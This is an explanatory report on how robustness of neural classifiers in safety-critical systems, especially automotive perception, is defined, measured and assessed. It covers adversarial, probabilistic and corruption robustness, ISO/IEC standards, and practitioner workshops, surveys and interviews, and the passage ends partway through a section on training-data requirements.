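# How practitioners evaluate the robustness of neural networks in safety-critical systems

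## What robustness means for a neural classifier and how it is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training sets from example data. Neural networks are candidates for driving cars, diagnosing disease and managing power grids. These tasks are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can injure people or do comparable harm. A model or system has robustness if it still behaves acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change in stated ways, for example because of fog, a worn sensor, a move to another country or a deliberate attack.

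Researchers have written a great deal about how to measure robustness. In *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 400 papers on image recognition alone. Evidence about which of the proposed methods practitioners use comes mostly from interviews, workshops and questionnaires. Practitioners here are people whose job is to build, test, assure or operate safety-critical systems that use neural networks.

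Saying that a neural network was tested for robustness conveys little by itself, because the term is broad and used inconsistently. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), technical report TR 24029-1 from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines robustness as an AI system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". No finite test can cover every circumstance, and the report partly acknowledges this. It considers a goal such as robustness to inputs unlike the training data too vague to assess, because a network can meet it fully or miss it fully depending on which inputs are chosen. Standards also disagree about how robustness relates to reliability. Wang and colleagues found one draft quality model that treats robustness as part of reliability, and two other documents that treat reliability as part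 of robustness.

### Robustness around a single input

A classifier takes an input x, for instance the brightness values of an image's pixels, computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score, f(x). A perturbation is a change to the input, which turns x into another input x′. To say how large the change is, one needs a distance, written ‖x′ − x‖. A common choice is the largest change to any single number in the input. Another is ordinary straight-line distance. A classifier is locally robust at x, up to a limit ε, if

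f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Because the property must hold for every x′ within the limit, a single x′ with a different class breaks it, however unlikely that input is to occur in practice. Adversarial robustness is robustness to inputs altered on purpose to cause an error. Researchers usually judge it by the worst case within the limit, after stating what the attacker can know and change (the threat model). An altered input that causes an error is an adversarial example, and the distance from x to the nearest one is the robustness radius at x.

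The formula requires only that the class stay the same, so a classifier can satisfy it at x even if it misclassifies x. It also applies to only one input at a time. Leino and colleagues, whose work Wang's group reviews, argued that no classifier can satisfy it everywhere unless it assigns every input to the same class, because some inputs always lie next to the boundary between two classes. Overall robustness therefore has to be measured on a sample of inputs, for example as the share of test images that have an adversarial example within ε, or as the average radius.

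Probabilistic robustness replaces "every" with a probability. The assessor first states a distribution of random perturbations and then asks how often the class survives them:

PR(x, ε) = P[ f(x′) = f(x) ], where x′ is a random input within ε of x.

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines it this way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, count a trial as a success only if the output matches the true label, so a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer doesn't count as robust. In support of the measure, Zhao argues that worst cases matter when someone is looking for them, but that in a setting without attackers it can be enough to keep the risk of failure below an acceptable threshold.

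Corruption robustness concerns changes that arise without an attacker, such as noise, blur, fog or sensor wear. Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) makes the usual distinction between corruption robustness, which is average performance over a set of corruptions, and adversarial robustness, which is the worst performance on small changes tailored to the classifier. Corruption robustness also differs from probabilistic robustness, although both are averages and people sometimes treat them as the same. Fog, for example, can change an image's pixels far more than the small ε used for probabilistic robustness allows.

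### An illustrative example

An invented classifier, simple enough to check by hand, shows how much these measures can differ. It multiplies each of its 400 inputs by a weight of 0.05, adds the results and a constant to get a score, and outputs "obstacle" when the score is above zero. The test point has a score of 0.6.

An attacker who can shift every input by up to ε lowers the score most by reducing all 400 inputs by ε. The score then falls by 400 × 0.05 × ε = 20ε, which exceeds 0.6 when ε exceeds 0.03. The robustness radius is therefore 0.03, and the classifier is not locally robust at ε = 0.05.

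Suppose instead that each input moves independently, by a random amount spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05. The weighted sum of the 400 changes has a standard deviation of √400 × 0.05 × 0.05/√3, about 0.029. The score must fall by 0.6 to flip the decision, or about 21 standard deviations. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded terms, shows that the probability of this is below 10⁻³¹. So the same classifier, at the same point and with the same limit, fails the worst-case condition but has a probabilistic robustness of practically 1.

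A tester can't calculate a real network's failure rate algebraically and would estimate it by sampling instead. Suppose 1,000 random trials produce no failure. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of that result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% at p ≈ 0.003. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%. This bound is valid but very loose. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, which is why researchers have turned to methods for rare events. Zhao tabulates 15 papers on estimators, several of which use multi-level splitting, a technique that estimates the probability of a rare failure through a sequence of less rare steps.

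The reassuring figure depends entirely on the assumption that the input changes are independent. Suppose the sensor ages and every input now reads 0.04 too low. Each change is within the 0.05 limit, but together they lower the score by 0.8 and flip the decision without any attack. Wang and colleagues note that natural corruptions change neighbouring pixels together, so a ball of small, unrelated changes models them poorly. A claim of probabilistic robustness therefore means little unless it specifies the distribution of input changes.

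*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows that a linear classifier's tolerance to random noise equals its worst-case radius times a factor that depends on the weights, up to constants set by the accepted failure rate. For 400 equal weights the factor is 20, the square root of the number of inputs. In the example, random changes must reach about ±0.45, some 15 times the worst-case 0.03, before 1% of them flip the decision. A classifier that used only one of its inputs would have a factor of 1 and no gap between random and worst-case tolerance. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had earlier calculated a ratio of at least 15 for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs.

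Deep networks are not linear, but Franceschi and colleagues extended the result to classifiers whose boundary is nearly flat close to the input, and their predictions matched experiments on the leading image networks of the time. Randomness gives much less protection when an adversary has even a little control over the noise. According to *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), an adversary who can choose freely within a random 1% of the input's dimensions needs only about ten times the worst-case distance, while purely random noise would need nearly 400 times that distance for an image of 150,000 numbers.

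Training a network for worst-case robustness can also improve its probabilistic robustness. Zhang and colleagues compared training methods across 229 models and seven datasets. Adversarial training, which generates worst-case examples and trains the network on them, usually improved probabilistic robustness more than the methods designed for that purpose, but it reduced accuracy on unaltered inputs.

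### Inputs unlike the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in the training data. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft third part of the standards series, illustrates both with a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany. An Austrian speaker uses words and pronunciations outside the intended domain. In a related example, the developers expected equal numbers of men and women, but 80% of the speakers are men. Each of those recordings is ordinary, but the error rate can still change because the proportion of men differs from what the developers expected.

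The draft puts both cases under out-of-distribution robustness, but they call for different tools. A detector that examines one recording at a time may flag the Austrian speaker, but it can't detect a shift in which only the proportions change. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) draws the same distinction, reporting that there is plenty of work on detecting shift sample by sample but not yet a principled way to analyse robustness to a shift in the distribution as a whole.

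Whether an input counts as outside depends on the chosen boundary. In automated driving, that boundary is the operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, speeds) in which a system is meant to work. The network itself should handle inputs within this domain, but for inputs outside it, the better response may be to stop trusting the network. A runtime monitor checks the model during operation and signals when its output should not be relied on. Under the 2025 draft, detecting a disturbance and handing control to an operator is a form of robustness, and the test should then assess the detection.

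### The families of assessment

TR 24029-1 sets out a six-step workflow. The assessors state the robustness goals and metrics, plan the tests, run them, analyse the outcomes, interpret them, and decide whether the system has met the objective. If it has not, they return to whichever step was deficient. The acceptance criterion is the threshold a test result must meet for the system to pass. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft requires an organisation to set these thresholds before the assessment but supplies no numbers. The organisation is expected to base them on the task, the domain and existing good practice.

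The technical report sorts methods for assessing robustness into three groups. Statistical methods compute reproducible measures on specified datasets. Formal methods prove that a mathematical property holds over a domain. Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement, and another team may not be able to reproduce their results.

| Family | Group | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
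|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-based test | Statistical | A failing input exists within the limit | Whether a stronger attack would succeed where this one did not |
| Corruption test | Statistical | Average performance on the chosen corruptions | Other corruptions, and how often each occurs in use |
| Statistical estimate | Statistical | A bound on the failure probability under a stated distribution | Failures under any other distribution, and very rare ones |
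| Formal verification | Formal | The property holds for every input in a region, or a counterexample exists | Inputs outside the region, and whatever the property omits |
| Field trial | Empirical | Behaviour was satisfactory in the situations tried | Situations that did not come up |

The report's categories of methods overlap. For example, its clause on empirical methods includes benchmarking, but a corruption benchmark with fixed images and an accuracy score also fits its description of a statistical method.

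Attack-based tests search for adversarial examples. A typical algorithm, projected gradient descent, calculates which small change to the input would increase the classifier's error fastest, makes that change, brings the result back within the limit if necessary, and repeats. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the robustness radius, because it shows that the classifier fails in one direction at a certain distance. Inputs beyond that distance can still be classified correctly. In the example above, raising every input by 0.05 lifts the score to 1.6 and makes the decision safer. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that the bound certifies failure for the inputs beyond it. A failed attack is even weaker evidence, because a better attack might have succeeded. Wang and colleagues report that Dong and colleagues built a benchmark for adversarial robustness,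 and that Croce and colleagues later objected that its attacks were not the best available and that it had overestimated robustness in some cases.

The reference benchmark for corruption tests, by Hendrycks and Dietterich, applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to a standard set of photographs, giving 75 variants. Such tests are easy to run on a network of any size, but choosing which corruptions to include is difficult. Two corruptions overlap when networks that resist one also tend to resist the other. A benchmark full of overlapping corruptions gives too much weight to one kind of resilience, so *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) proposes a score to measure the overlap. Wang's group adds that benchmark designers set the severity levels more or less arbitrarily. A high benchmark score is evidence of robustness to the corruptions tested.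 Applying that result to a particular road or hospital requires an argument that those corruptions resemble the ones that occur there.

Statistical estimates depend on the input distribution, as the worked example showed, but they come with a stated confidence, which fixed test sets lack. ISO/IEC's draft calls them "not sound", meaning that they give no guarantee, but notes that they can explore the whole input space and find counterexamples. Other testing tools include metamorphic tests, which check whether related inputs produce outputs that are related as expected, and coverage criteria, which measure how much of the network or its domain the tests have exercised.

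Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a defined region. For the invented classifier, if no input changes by more than 0.02, the score cannot fall below 0.6 − 20 × 0.02 = 0.2, so the decision stays the same. Networks with many layers need more complex proofs. Complete methods analyze the whole network with a solver and give an exact answer, but they need so much computation that they only work for small networks. Incomplete methods calculate, layer by layer, ranges wide enough to contain every possible output. The property holds if the range for the correct class does not overlap the others, and the result is inconclusive if it does. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), the second part of the series, lists a proof, a counterexample and an inconclusive result as the possible outcomes of formal methods.

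A proof also needs a specification of the input changes it covers, and "every pixel changes by at most ε" describes rain poorly. Some researchers therefore include a second neural network in the specification, a generative model trained to reproduce real-world shifts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee is then only as good as the generative model. The proof still holds for the specification, but the specification may not match the real-world shift.

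ISO/IEC's 2021 report defines a field trial as a trial of a new system in the actual situations for which it is intended, perhaps with a restricted group of users. Of the families of methods described here, only field trials don't require someone to list the relevant disturbances beforehand. However, their evidence is limited to what happens to occur during the trial, and it depends partly on the observers' judgement.

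According to the report, none of these methods assesses robustness as a whole. Each provides a partial indicator, and the assessor has to combine them. Assessing safety takes a further step, because every method except the field trial usually measures only the model. Zhao insists that safety is a property of the system, which may have redundant sensors, fail-safes and a human supervisor. Engineers also measure system reliability in different units. They use failures per hour for flight control, which runs continuously, and the probability of failure per demand for a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown. Zhao writes that how to derive either figure rigorously from a model's probabilistic robustness is still an open research question.

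### What interviews, workshops and questionnaires can show

Researchers mostly learn what practitioners do by asking them, because papers and standards describe what people could do. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher works from a list of topics and follows up on the answers. This works well for learning why a team dropped a tool or who decided that a test result was good enough. A workshop with several practitioners can bring out disagreements that separate interviews would miss, though senior or talkative participants may steer the result. A questionnaire reaches more people and yields counts, but its wording is fixed and nobody can clarify it.

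Small interview studies are better at finding practices than at estimating how common they are. If one engineer in five used a method and 12 interviewees were drawn at random, the chance that none of them used it would be 0.8¹², or about 7%. The study would probably find the method, but it would provide little evidence about whether the true share was 10% or 40%.

The interviewees are also rarely chosen at random. Most studies of engineers use convenience samples, made up of people the researchers could reach through their own contacts, professional networks or mailing lists and who agreed to take part. People interested in robustness are more likely to answer a survey about it, which would tend to make the field look more diligent than it is. A random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points around a result of 50%. That margin does not apply to a convenience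 sample of 100, because the main error comes from who is missing, and recruiting more people in the same way does not correct it.

Better sampling would not fix the problems with self-report. People misremember, describe the official process instead of the shortcuts they took, and prefer to sound careful. In safety-critical companies, they may also be under confidentiality agreements that cover the most informative details, such as acceptance thresholds and failures in the field. Respondents may also mean different things by the same answer. Of two who tick "we evaluate robustness", one may run gradient attacks and the other may drive a test car in the rain. Researchers can check answers against test reports, code repositories or direct observation. Without such checks, a finding that 60% of respondents use a method is only a measure of how many said they use it.

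## Automotive workshops and a survey of safety-critical software engineers

Car makers develop safety-related electronics and software under ISO 26262, a functional-safety standard that predates practical interest in neural networks for vehicles. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) recorded engineers' early views of the mismatch between the standard and neural networks. The study was part of SMILE, a Swedish project whose partners were the research institute RISE, AB Volvo, Volvo Cars and the firms QRTech and Semcon.

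Experts from the partner companies met for six workshops, about one a month. Meanwhile, the researchers reviewed 64 academic papers on checking safety-critical systems that use machine learning, starting from 14 papers and following citations in both directions. They then used a web questionnaire to ask practitioners to rate the challenges and solutions from those papers.

The questionnaire ran in July and August 2017 and received 49 responses. The researchers recruited a convenience sample by inviting the project's contacts and advertising in LinkedIn groups on safety-critical development. Twenty respondents worked mainly in the automotive industry and 14 in aerospace, with smaller numbers in railways, the process industry and government or the military. Thirty-eight worked in Europe. Seventeen were system architects, ten were product developers and seven were managers.

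The respondents knew safety engineering better than machine learning. Sixteen could implement a machine-learning solution, alone or with guidance, but 25 had only a basic awareness of the subject and eight had no knowledge of it. None claimed to be an expert. The questions also concerned what respondents considered important or promising, so the answers are opinions about methods, not reports of using them. Twenty-nine agreed that machine learning in safety-critical applications would be important to their organisation, and the same number said their organisation found such features particularly hard to verify. Only ten thought their organisation was well prepared.

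### "Something you can trust"

Robustness came up in most of the workshop discussions. Borg and colleagues had a technical definition from the engineering association IEEE, which concerns how well a component works with invalid inputs or in stressful conditions. The participants usually translated the word as "something you can trust", which is much broader and can't be tested directly. For example, a network that gives the same wrong answer in sunshine and in fog is stable but untrustworthy.

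The researchers gave everyone a simple shared example, a classifier that labels camera images by whether an animal is present. Each image leads to one of four outcomes.

| | Animal present | No animal present |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier reports an animal | True positive: the vehicle can react | False positive: needless emergency braking, with a risk of a rear-end collision |
| Classifier reports nothing | False negative: the vehicle may hit the animal | True negative: the vehicle drives on |

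The participants wanted few errors of either kind, even when the image was poor or conditions changed, for example at dusk, in rain or in sun glare. This requirement is close to corruption robustness.

False alarms matter as well as misses because a vehicle's camera takes so many pictures. Suppose it takes ten a second, or 36,000 an hour, and the classifier wrongly reports an animal in 0.01% of them. If the vehicle braked on every report, it would brake unnecessarily three or four times an hour. A real system would probably compare successive images before braking, which would remove many isolated errors but not those that persist from image to image, such as a bush that looks like a deer from every angle.

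Engineers can't solve the problem just by making the classifier more cautious. The classifier typically computes a score and reports an animal when the score exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, it detects more animals but also raises more false alarms. If rain makes the scores of animals and bushes overlap, no threshold will restore both error rates to their good-weather levels. The network then needs better training data, or the vehicle needs another sensor.

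Workshop participants agreed that careful selection of training data was essential for robustness. The data had to match the place where the vehicle would drive and details such as the camera's position, orientation and aperture. Because SMILE included makers of both cars and trucks, the participants discussed whether images taken from a car could train a network for a truck, whose camera sits much higher. They also saw a need to measure how well training data matches a vehicle's operating environment. The participants discussed this as a matter of robustness, though researchers would call it a concern about distribution shift.

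### How respondents rated the challenges

Robustness was the only challenge in the questionnaire with a median rating of "extremely important", the top of a five-point scale. Twenty-nine people chose that rating, which was 69% of those who rated robustness. Seven others did not rate it. The other six challenges had a median one step lower, at "moderately important". They were the size of the input space (state-space explosion), lack of transparency, combining learned and conventional components, specifying requirements, specifying tests, and adversarial attacks. Adversarial attacks seemed slightly less urgent than the rest.

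It is unclear what the respondents were endorsing. Borg and colleagues defined the robustness category as operation with invalid inputs or in stressful conditions, and listed attacks separately. If respondents used this definition, the result shows concern about problems such as fog and faulty sensors. But if they understood robustness as the workshop participants did, they were rating the importance of trustworthiness, which few safety engineers would call unimportant. The researchers recognised the ambiguity and called for a study of what the industry means by robustness.

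Respondents who knew more about machine learning tended to rate state-space explosion and transparency as more important, with rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.61 respectively, where 1 is perfect agreement. Twelve people gave no rating for state-space explosion and 11 gave none for transparency. Robustness may have been rated highest partly because engineers already know the word.

The free-text answers have a similar vocabulary problem. Three respondents named non-determinism as the main challenge of machine learning, but a trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input. The respondents may have meant that nobody can predict the network's output for a new input, which is a different difficulty and requires different tests.

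### How they rated the solutions

The questionnaire listed five kinds of solution. Formal methods prove that a specification holds. Control theory, the mathematics of regulating a changing system, can help verify how a learning system behaves. Probabilistic methods include confidence intervals and uncertainty calculations. Process guidelines cover matters such as how to collect training data, and simulated test cases run the system in artificial situations. The table compares the ratings with the number of distinct proposals in the reviewed papers. Those counts come from the journal version of the study (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019).

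| Solution | Median rating | Most common rating | No rating, of 49 | Proposals in the papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated test cases | Moderately promising | Extremely promising | 8 | 5 (as "test case design") |
| Formal methods | Moderately promising | Moderately promising | 8 | 8 |
| Control theory | Moderately promising | Moderately promising | 13 | 7 |
| Process guidelines | Moderately promising | Somewhat promising | 8 | 4 |
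| Probabilistic methods | Somewhat promising | Somewhat promising | 10 | 7 |

Formal methods, control theory and probabilistic methods account for 22 of the 31 proposals. Borg and colleagues conclude that academia has concentrated on these three while industry sees more promise in simulation. Respondents did rate simulated test cases most favorably, with 18 calling them extremely promising and 12 moderately promising, together 73% of those who gave a rating. But formal methods had the same median rating, so the figures show a preference for simulation without showing that engineers dismissed formal methods. Later studies offer more direct evidence on that question.

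The survey results are also only loosely comparable with the literature. The papers' category was test case design, which includes algorithms that search for difficult situations, whereas respondents rated "simulated test cases". In addition, 29 of the 64 papers date from 2002 to 2007, when most of the work concerned neural networks in adaptive flight controllers. Such a controller may receive only a handful of sensor readings, which makes it far easier to analyse mathematically than a network that receives a whole camera image. Researchers and engineers may therefore seem to disagree partly because they had different systems in mind.

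Probabilistic methods came last. Respondents rated this broad category rather than specific techniques, so the result does not necessarily mean that engineers would be reluctant to adopt probabilistic robustness.

A simulator can place a deer on a wet road at dusk thousands of times without endangering anyone, and the tester always knows the correct answer. The workshop participants wanted simulation to cover both normal traffic and rare, dangerous situations, partly because writing test cases by hand would take too long. But a network may respond differently to artificial images than to real ones, so testers also need evidence that the simulation represents real roads. Knauss and colleagues, whose study Borg's group reviews, interviewed 26 experts in five countries about testing automated vehicles, and the major challenges they reported included simulation and the modelling of sensors.

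### The safety cage

Workshop participants also favoured a "safety cage", a runtime monitor that can take control away from the network. The questionnaire had no question about it. The closest thing to support in the survey is a comment from one automotive architect, who expected any autonomous driving to stay within "guard rails".

In the version discussed at the workshops, the cage continuously examines the network's input images. A novelty detector estimates whether each image resembles the training data. If it does not, the cage switches to a "safe track", a control system with no machine learning in it. Heckemann and colleagues, who had earlier proposed safety cages for cars, suggested responses such as an emergency stop or a reduced level of service.

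Heckemann and colleagues proposed developing the complicated driving function under ordinary quality management and holding the much simpler cage to a stricter safety level. The argument for this design is that engineers would not need to show that the network is always right, only that the cage detects when the network is in a situation it can't handle and that the safe track works.

That argument depends on the cage being simple. Deciding whether a street scene resembles a million training images is much harder than checking that a speed is below a limit. Borg and colleagues expected deep learning to provide this novelty detection. If so, the safety argument depends on a second learned component, whose robustness engineers also have to establish.

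A novelty detector also can't catch every error, since networks sometimes misclassify ordinary images. In another paper that Borg's group discusses, Varshney and colleagues argued that a classifier should withhold its output when an input lies close to the boundary between classes or in a region with few training examples. A cage that detects only novelty covers the second case. Adler and colleagues suggested that different systems may need different cages, which would limit reuse. In later interviews, engineers of perception systems described further difficulties in specifying monitors.

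The workshops are weak evidence of how popular the safety cage was among engineers in general. The organisers repeatedly reminded participants to think about the whole system and gave the cage particular attention, and employees of AB Volvo and QRTech co-wrote the paper. The participants strongly encouraged the project to build a cage next, but as partners in the project they were not neutral.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a related design, a monitor called FAME that checks an AI component against formal specifications while it runs and triggers a safe state when it detects a failure. FAME's designers argue that it can serve as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262, but this is their own assessment, not a certifier's.

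### Questions about ISO 26262, then and now

Workshop participants listed questions they could not settle under ISO 26262. The standard covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. For each hazardous event, engineers rate how severe the injuries could be (S1 to S3), how probable the driving situation is (E1 to E4) and how hard the event would be to control (C1 to C3). The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, where D requires the strictest development and testing practices. Events below level A need only ordinary quality management, or "QM".

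*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that converts ratings into levels. The table is equivalent to adding the three numbers, where a total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Suppose a missed animal could cause life-threatening injuries (S3) in a situation of medium probability (E3), and drivers could normally still react (C2). The total is 8, so the function that prevents the miss would need to meet level B. The participants could work out the level, but they did not know how to apply the practices for that level to a neural network.

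Two later documents address the subject. ISO 21448, whose current edition dates from 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, for instance when a sensor cannot detect an obstacle in certain light. ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*; ISO, 2024) adapts both standards to AI components. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can produce faster than a full standard.

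The participants did not know whether ISO 26262 would treat a neural network as a software unit, the smallest testable piece of software, or as a component, which engineers assemble from units. ISO/PAS 8800 has an annex on identifying software units within systems based on neural networks, but it is informative, so it gives guidance without imposing requirements. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates a battery's charge, starts by separating the parts of the system that remain under ISO 26262 alone from the AI model and the AI system around it, which come under ISO/PAS 8800.

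ISO 26262 has target values for hardware failures, which engineers could use for neural networks if they could treat a network's mistakes in the same way. Chips and networks both have a failure rate that one can estimate, but they fail differently. A chip that fails at random does so at an unpredictable moment, whereas a network fails on particular inputs and will fail again when it receives them. A second chip is useful because the two seldom fail together, but a second copy of the same network makes the same mistake when given the same image. The network's error rate also changes with the weather and the road.

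ISO now lists "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" as separate sources of risk. A misclassification caused by gaps in the training data would be an output insufficiency, and one caused by a damaged memory chip would be a hardware error. This distinction is a reason not to apply the hardware targets to ordinary misclassifications.

An example from Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm shows why the distinction matters. A driver-assistance feature lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly concludes that a road is suitable, a driver may let go when the car still needs steering. Under ISO 26262, they rated the event QM because the driver remains responsible for the vehicle. Under ISO 21448, they found a hazard that required further assessment of the remaining risk, although no part had broken.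 They assumed for the example that the risk was too high and did not measure it, so the example shows how the two procedures differ but gives little evidence of how dangerous the feature is.

The participants understood ISO 26262 to demand complete test coverage. In conventional software, engineers derive tests from the requirements and then check which code those tests run. Untested code may point to a missing requirement or an unintended function. Ashmore and Banks (2021) explain in *Utility Of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures* that these two steps together give confidence that the requirements describe what the software does and does not do, although even full coverage does not guarantee error-free code.

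The method works because the behaviour of a conventional unit closely follows the structure of its code. But a typical image classifier performs much the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single picture of an empty road can run nearly all its code. What the network has learned is in its weights, so full code coverage reveals almost nothing about it. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on datasets and separate sections on testing the AI component. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), the standard's life cycle includes checking the quality and coverage of training and test data. For the animal detector, that would mean checking whether the test images include enough deer in the rain at dusk, and somebody would still have to decide how many are enough.

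Overall accuracy would be a poor target for the animal detector. If one image in 10,000 contains an animal, a classifier that never reports one is 99.99% accurate. Separate limits for misses and false alarms would avoid this problem, and engineers could set them for each kind of weather and light. ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on designing metrics and thresholds, and an annex that lists typical performance metrics.

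*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the specification assumes the hardest step is already done, which is converting the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The framework's developers argue that this has not been done for level 3 systems, which drive themselves in certain conditions but may require a person to take over. Zhao identified a similar gap in the opposite direction, the lack of a rigorous way to derive a system's failure rate from a model's probabilistic robustness.

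ISO acknowledges these limits in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, explaining that AI has too many uses and is changing too quickly for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. Each team therefore has to construct its own argument that its system is safe. The specification provides a structure for that argument, which engineers lacked in 2017, but it doesn't set sufficient levels of coverage or accuracy, so teams have to justify their own figures. It also doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. ISO has already marked the specification for revision, a status that the Serbian standards institute's catalogue dates to February 2026.

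Early evidence suggests that companies have been slow to build ISO/PAS 8800 into their procedures. For *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed 12 industry professionals, including researchers, and held six further interviews to evaluate their recommendations. Some individuals knew the specification, but their organisations largely lacked formal arrangements for conforming to it. Twelve interviews can't establish how common that is across the industry, and the thesis examined compliance in general, so it offers little evidence about how these teams test robustness.

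## Interviews with engineers of perception systems

A perception system turns data from cameras, radar and other sensors into a description of a vehicle's surroundings, such as where the lanes run and whether someone is about to cross the road. Most respondents to the 2017 questionnaire had at best a basic awareness of machine learning, but researchers later interviewed people who build these systems. Much of the difficulty they described arises before robustness testing starts, when a team has to write down what its model should withstand. Many interviewees had trouble doing that.

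### Who took part

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*. They chose five companies that work with both machine learning and safety-critical systems: a car maker, an automated-driving firm, a telecommunications company, a maker of industrial cameras and a small firm that optimises deep learning for connected devices. Eight interviewees worked in industry, in roles that included function developer, data scientist, requirements engineer and functional safety manager. The other two were academics who had worked with machine learning in industry. The researchers sorted 117 statements about training data and 77 about runtime monitors into 17 challenges. They relied on contacts at the companies to suggest interviewees, so they could not choose from the whole staff.

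The larger study covers driving automation only. For *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 people between December 2021 and April 2022. The interviewees worked for three car makers, a supplier and a data annotation company, which labels what each image contains. Five were product owners, but only one was a test engineer and one a system safety engineer. Five of the seven sessions had more than one participant.

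Habibullah and colleagues report how many people discussed each theme. For example, 17 of the 19 talked about breaking requirements down into smaller ones, and 12 talked about operational design domains. These numbers don't show how many people had a problem, because someone in a group may stay silent when a colleague has already made the point or a manager is listening.

The researchers presented their findings at a workshop, but their two papers differ on who attended. Habibullah and colleagues mention about 20 participants, many of them interviewees. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) reports 25 participants, including five interviewees. If the second account is right, the workshop was a better check on the findings, because people who confirm their own statements add little evidence.

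Neither study was mainly about robustness. In the larger one, it came up under the theme of whole-system quality, which eight people discussed. One participant described an overall goal for robustness and reliability, which the company was negotiating with its suppliers. Another warned that poor data makes estimates of robustness inaccurate, so the vehicle needs other safety measures to compensate. One interviewee named ISO/IEC TR 24029 among several emerging standards, though this doesn't show that the interviewee's company follows it.

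### Setting the boundary

In driving, the operational design domain sets the conditions that a model should withstand. In *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) asked 13 people how they define this domain. Seven worked for two suppliers, four worked for three car makers, and the other two came from a Japanese automotive research company and the Swedish Transport Administration.

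All 13 interviewees accepted the engineering association SAE's definition of an operational design domain, which covers matters such as environment, geography, time of day and traffic. They had more trouble applying it, partly because a phrase like "in good weather conditions" has no fixed meaning, so two teams can use it for different amounts of rain. Ten interviewees wanted the domain to describe the road and lanes explicitly. Most thought SAE's definition was incomplete and said its main omission was the state of the vehicle, including what its sensors can do. They also lacked a standard way to decide when a description of a domain is complete.

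Companies differed in how they began defining the design domain. One interviewee's team began with a use case, explored the situations in which it would occur and derived the domain from them. Another began with a provisional domain, selected use cases that fitted it and widened it as the team learned what the system could do. The second approach is practical, but it can make a claim of robustness less informative. If a team leaves out snow because its network performs badly in snow, the system may be robust throughout its domain but of little use in a Swedish winter. The ten-person study points to a related problem, that the design domain can depend on which data happen to be available.

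A domain can also be too narrow because developers don't know the real operating context. Interviewees in the 2022 study said such developers start with a very limited domain and extend it in small steps as they prove each step safe, which can lengthen development. The people who write the functions often don't help define the domain, and assumptions about it go unrecorded, so a developer may treat a guess about the road surface as fact.

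Standards bodies have since worked on the vocabulary. Some interviewees in the larger study already followed PAS 1883, a British specification from 2020. ISO published its own taxonomy of operational design domains, ISO 34503, in 2023. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026), a paper on perception with vision-language models, cites both. A shared vocabulary makes descriptions easier to compare, but each team must still set its own limits, such as how much rain its vehicle should handle.

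### From the boundary to the data

Since a network learns from examples, the team has to turn the conditions in the domain into requirements for its training images. Six of the ten people in Heyn and colleagues' study described missing requirements for variety or missing criteria for completeness. One had been told to collect data in varying weather but didn't know what that meant. Another asked how much of the data "should be in darkness", and how much in rain and snow. Four reported a lack of guidelines for selecting data. Without them, teams may rely on "grown habits" that nobody has properly documented.

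An instruction to vary the weather in a dataset is hard to follow, partly because it doesn't specify whether the dataset should match everyday driving or include enough images of rare conditions to test them well. Suppose 2% of a car's driving takes place in snow. A dataset of 100,000 images that matches everyday driving would contain 2,000 images of snow, and perhaps only a few of those would show a pedestrian. Adding more images of snow gives better evidence about performance in snow, but the average accuracy on the enlarged dataset no longer estimates accuracy in everyday driving.

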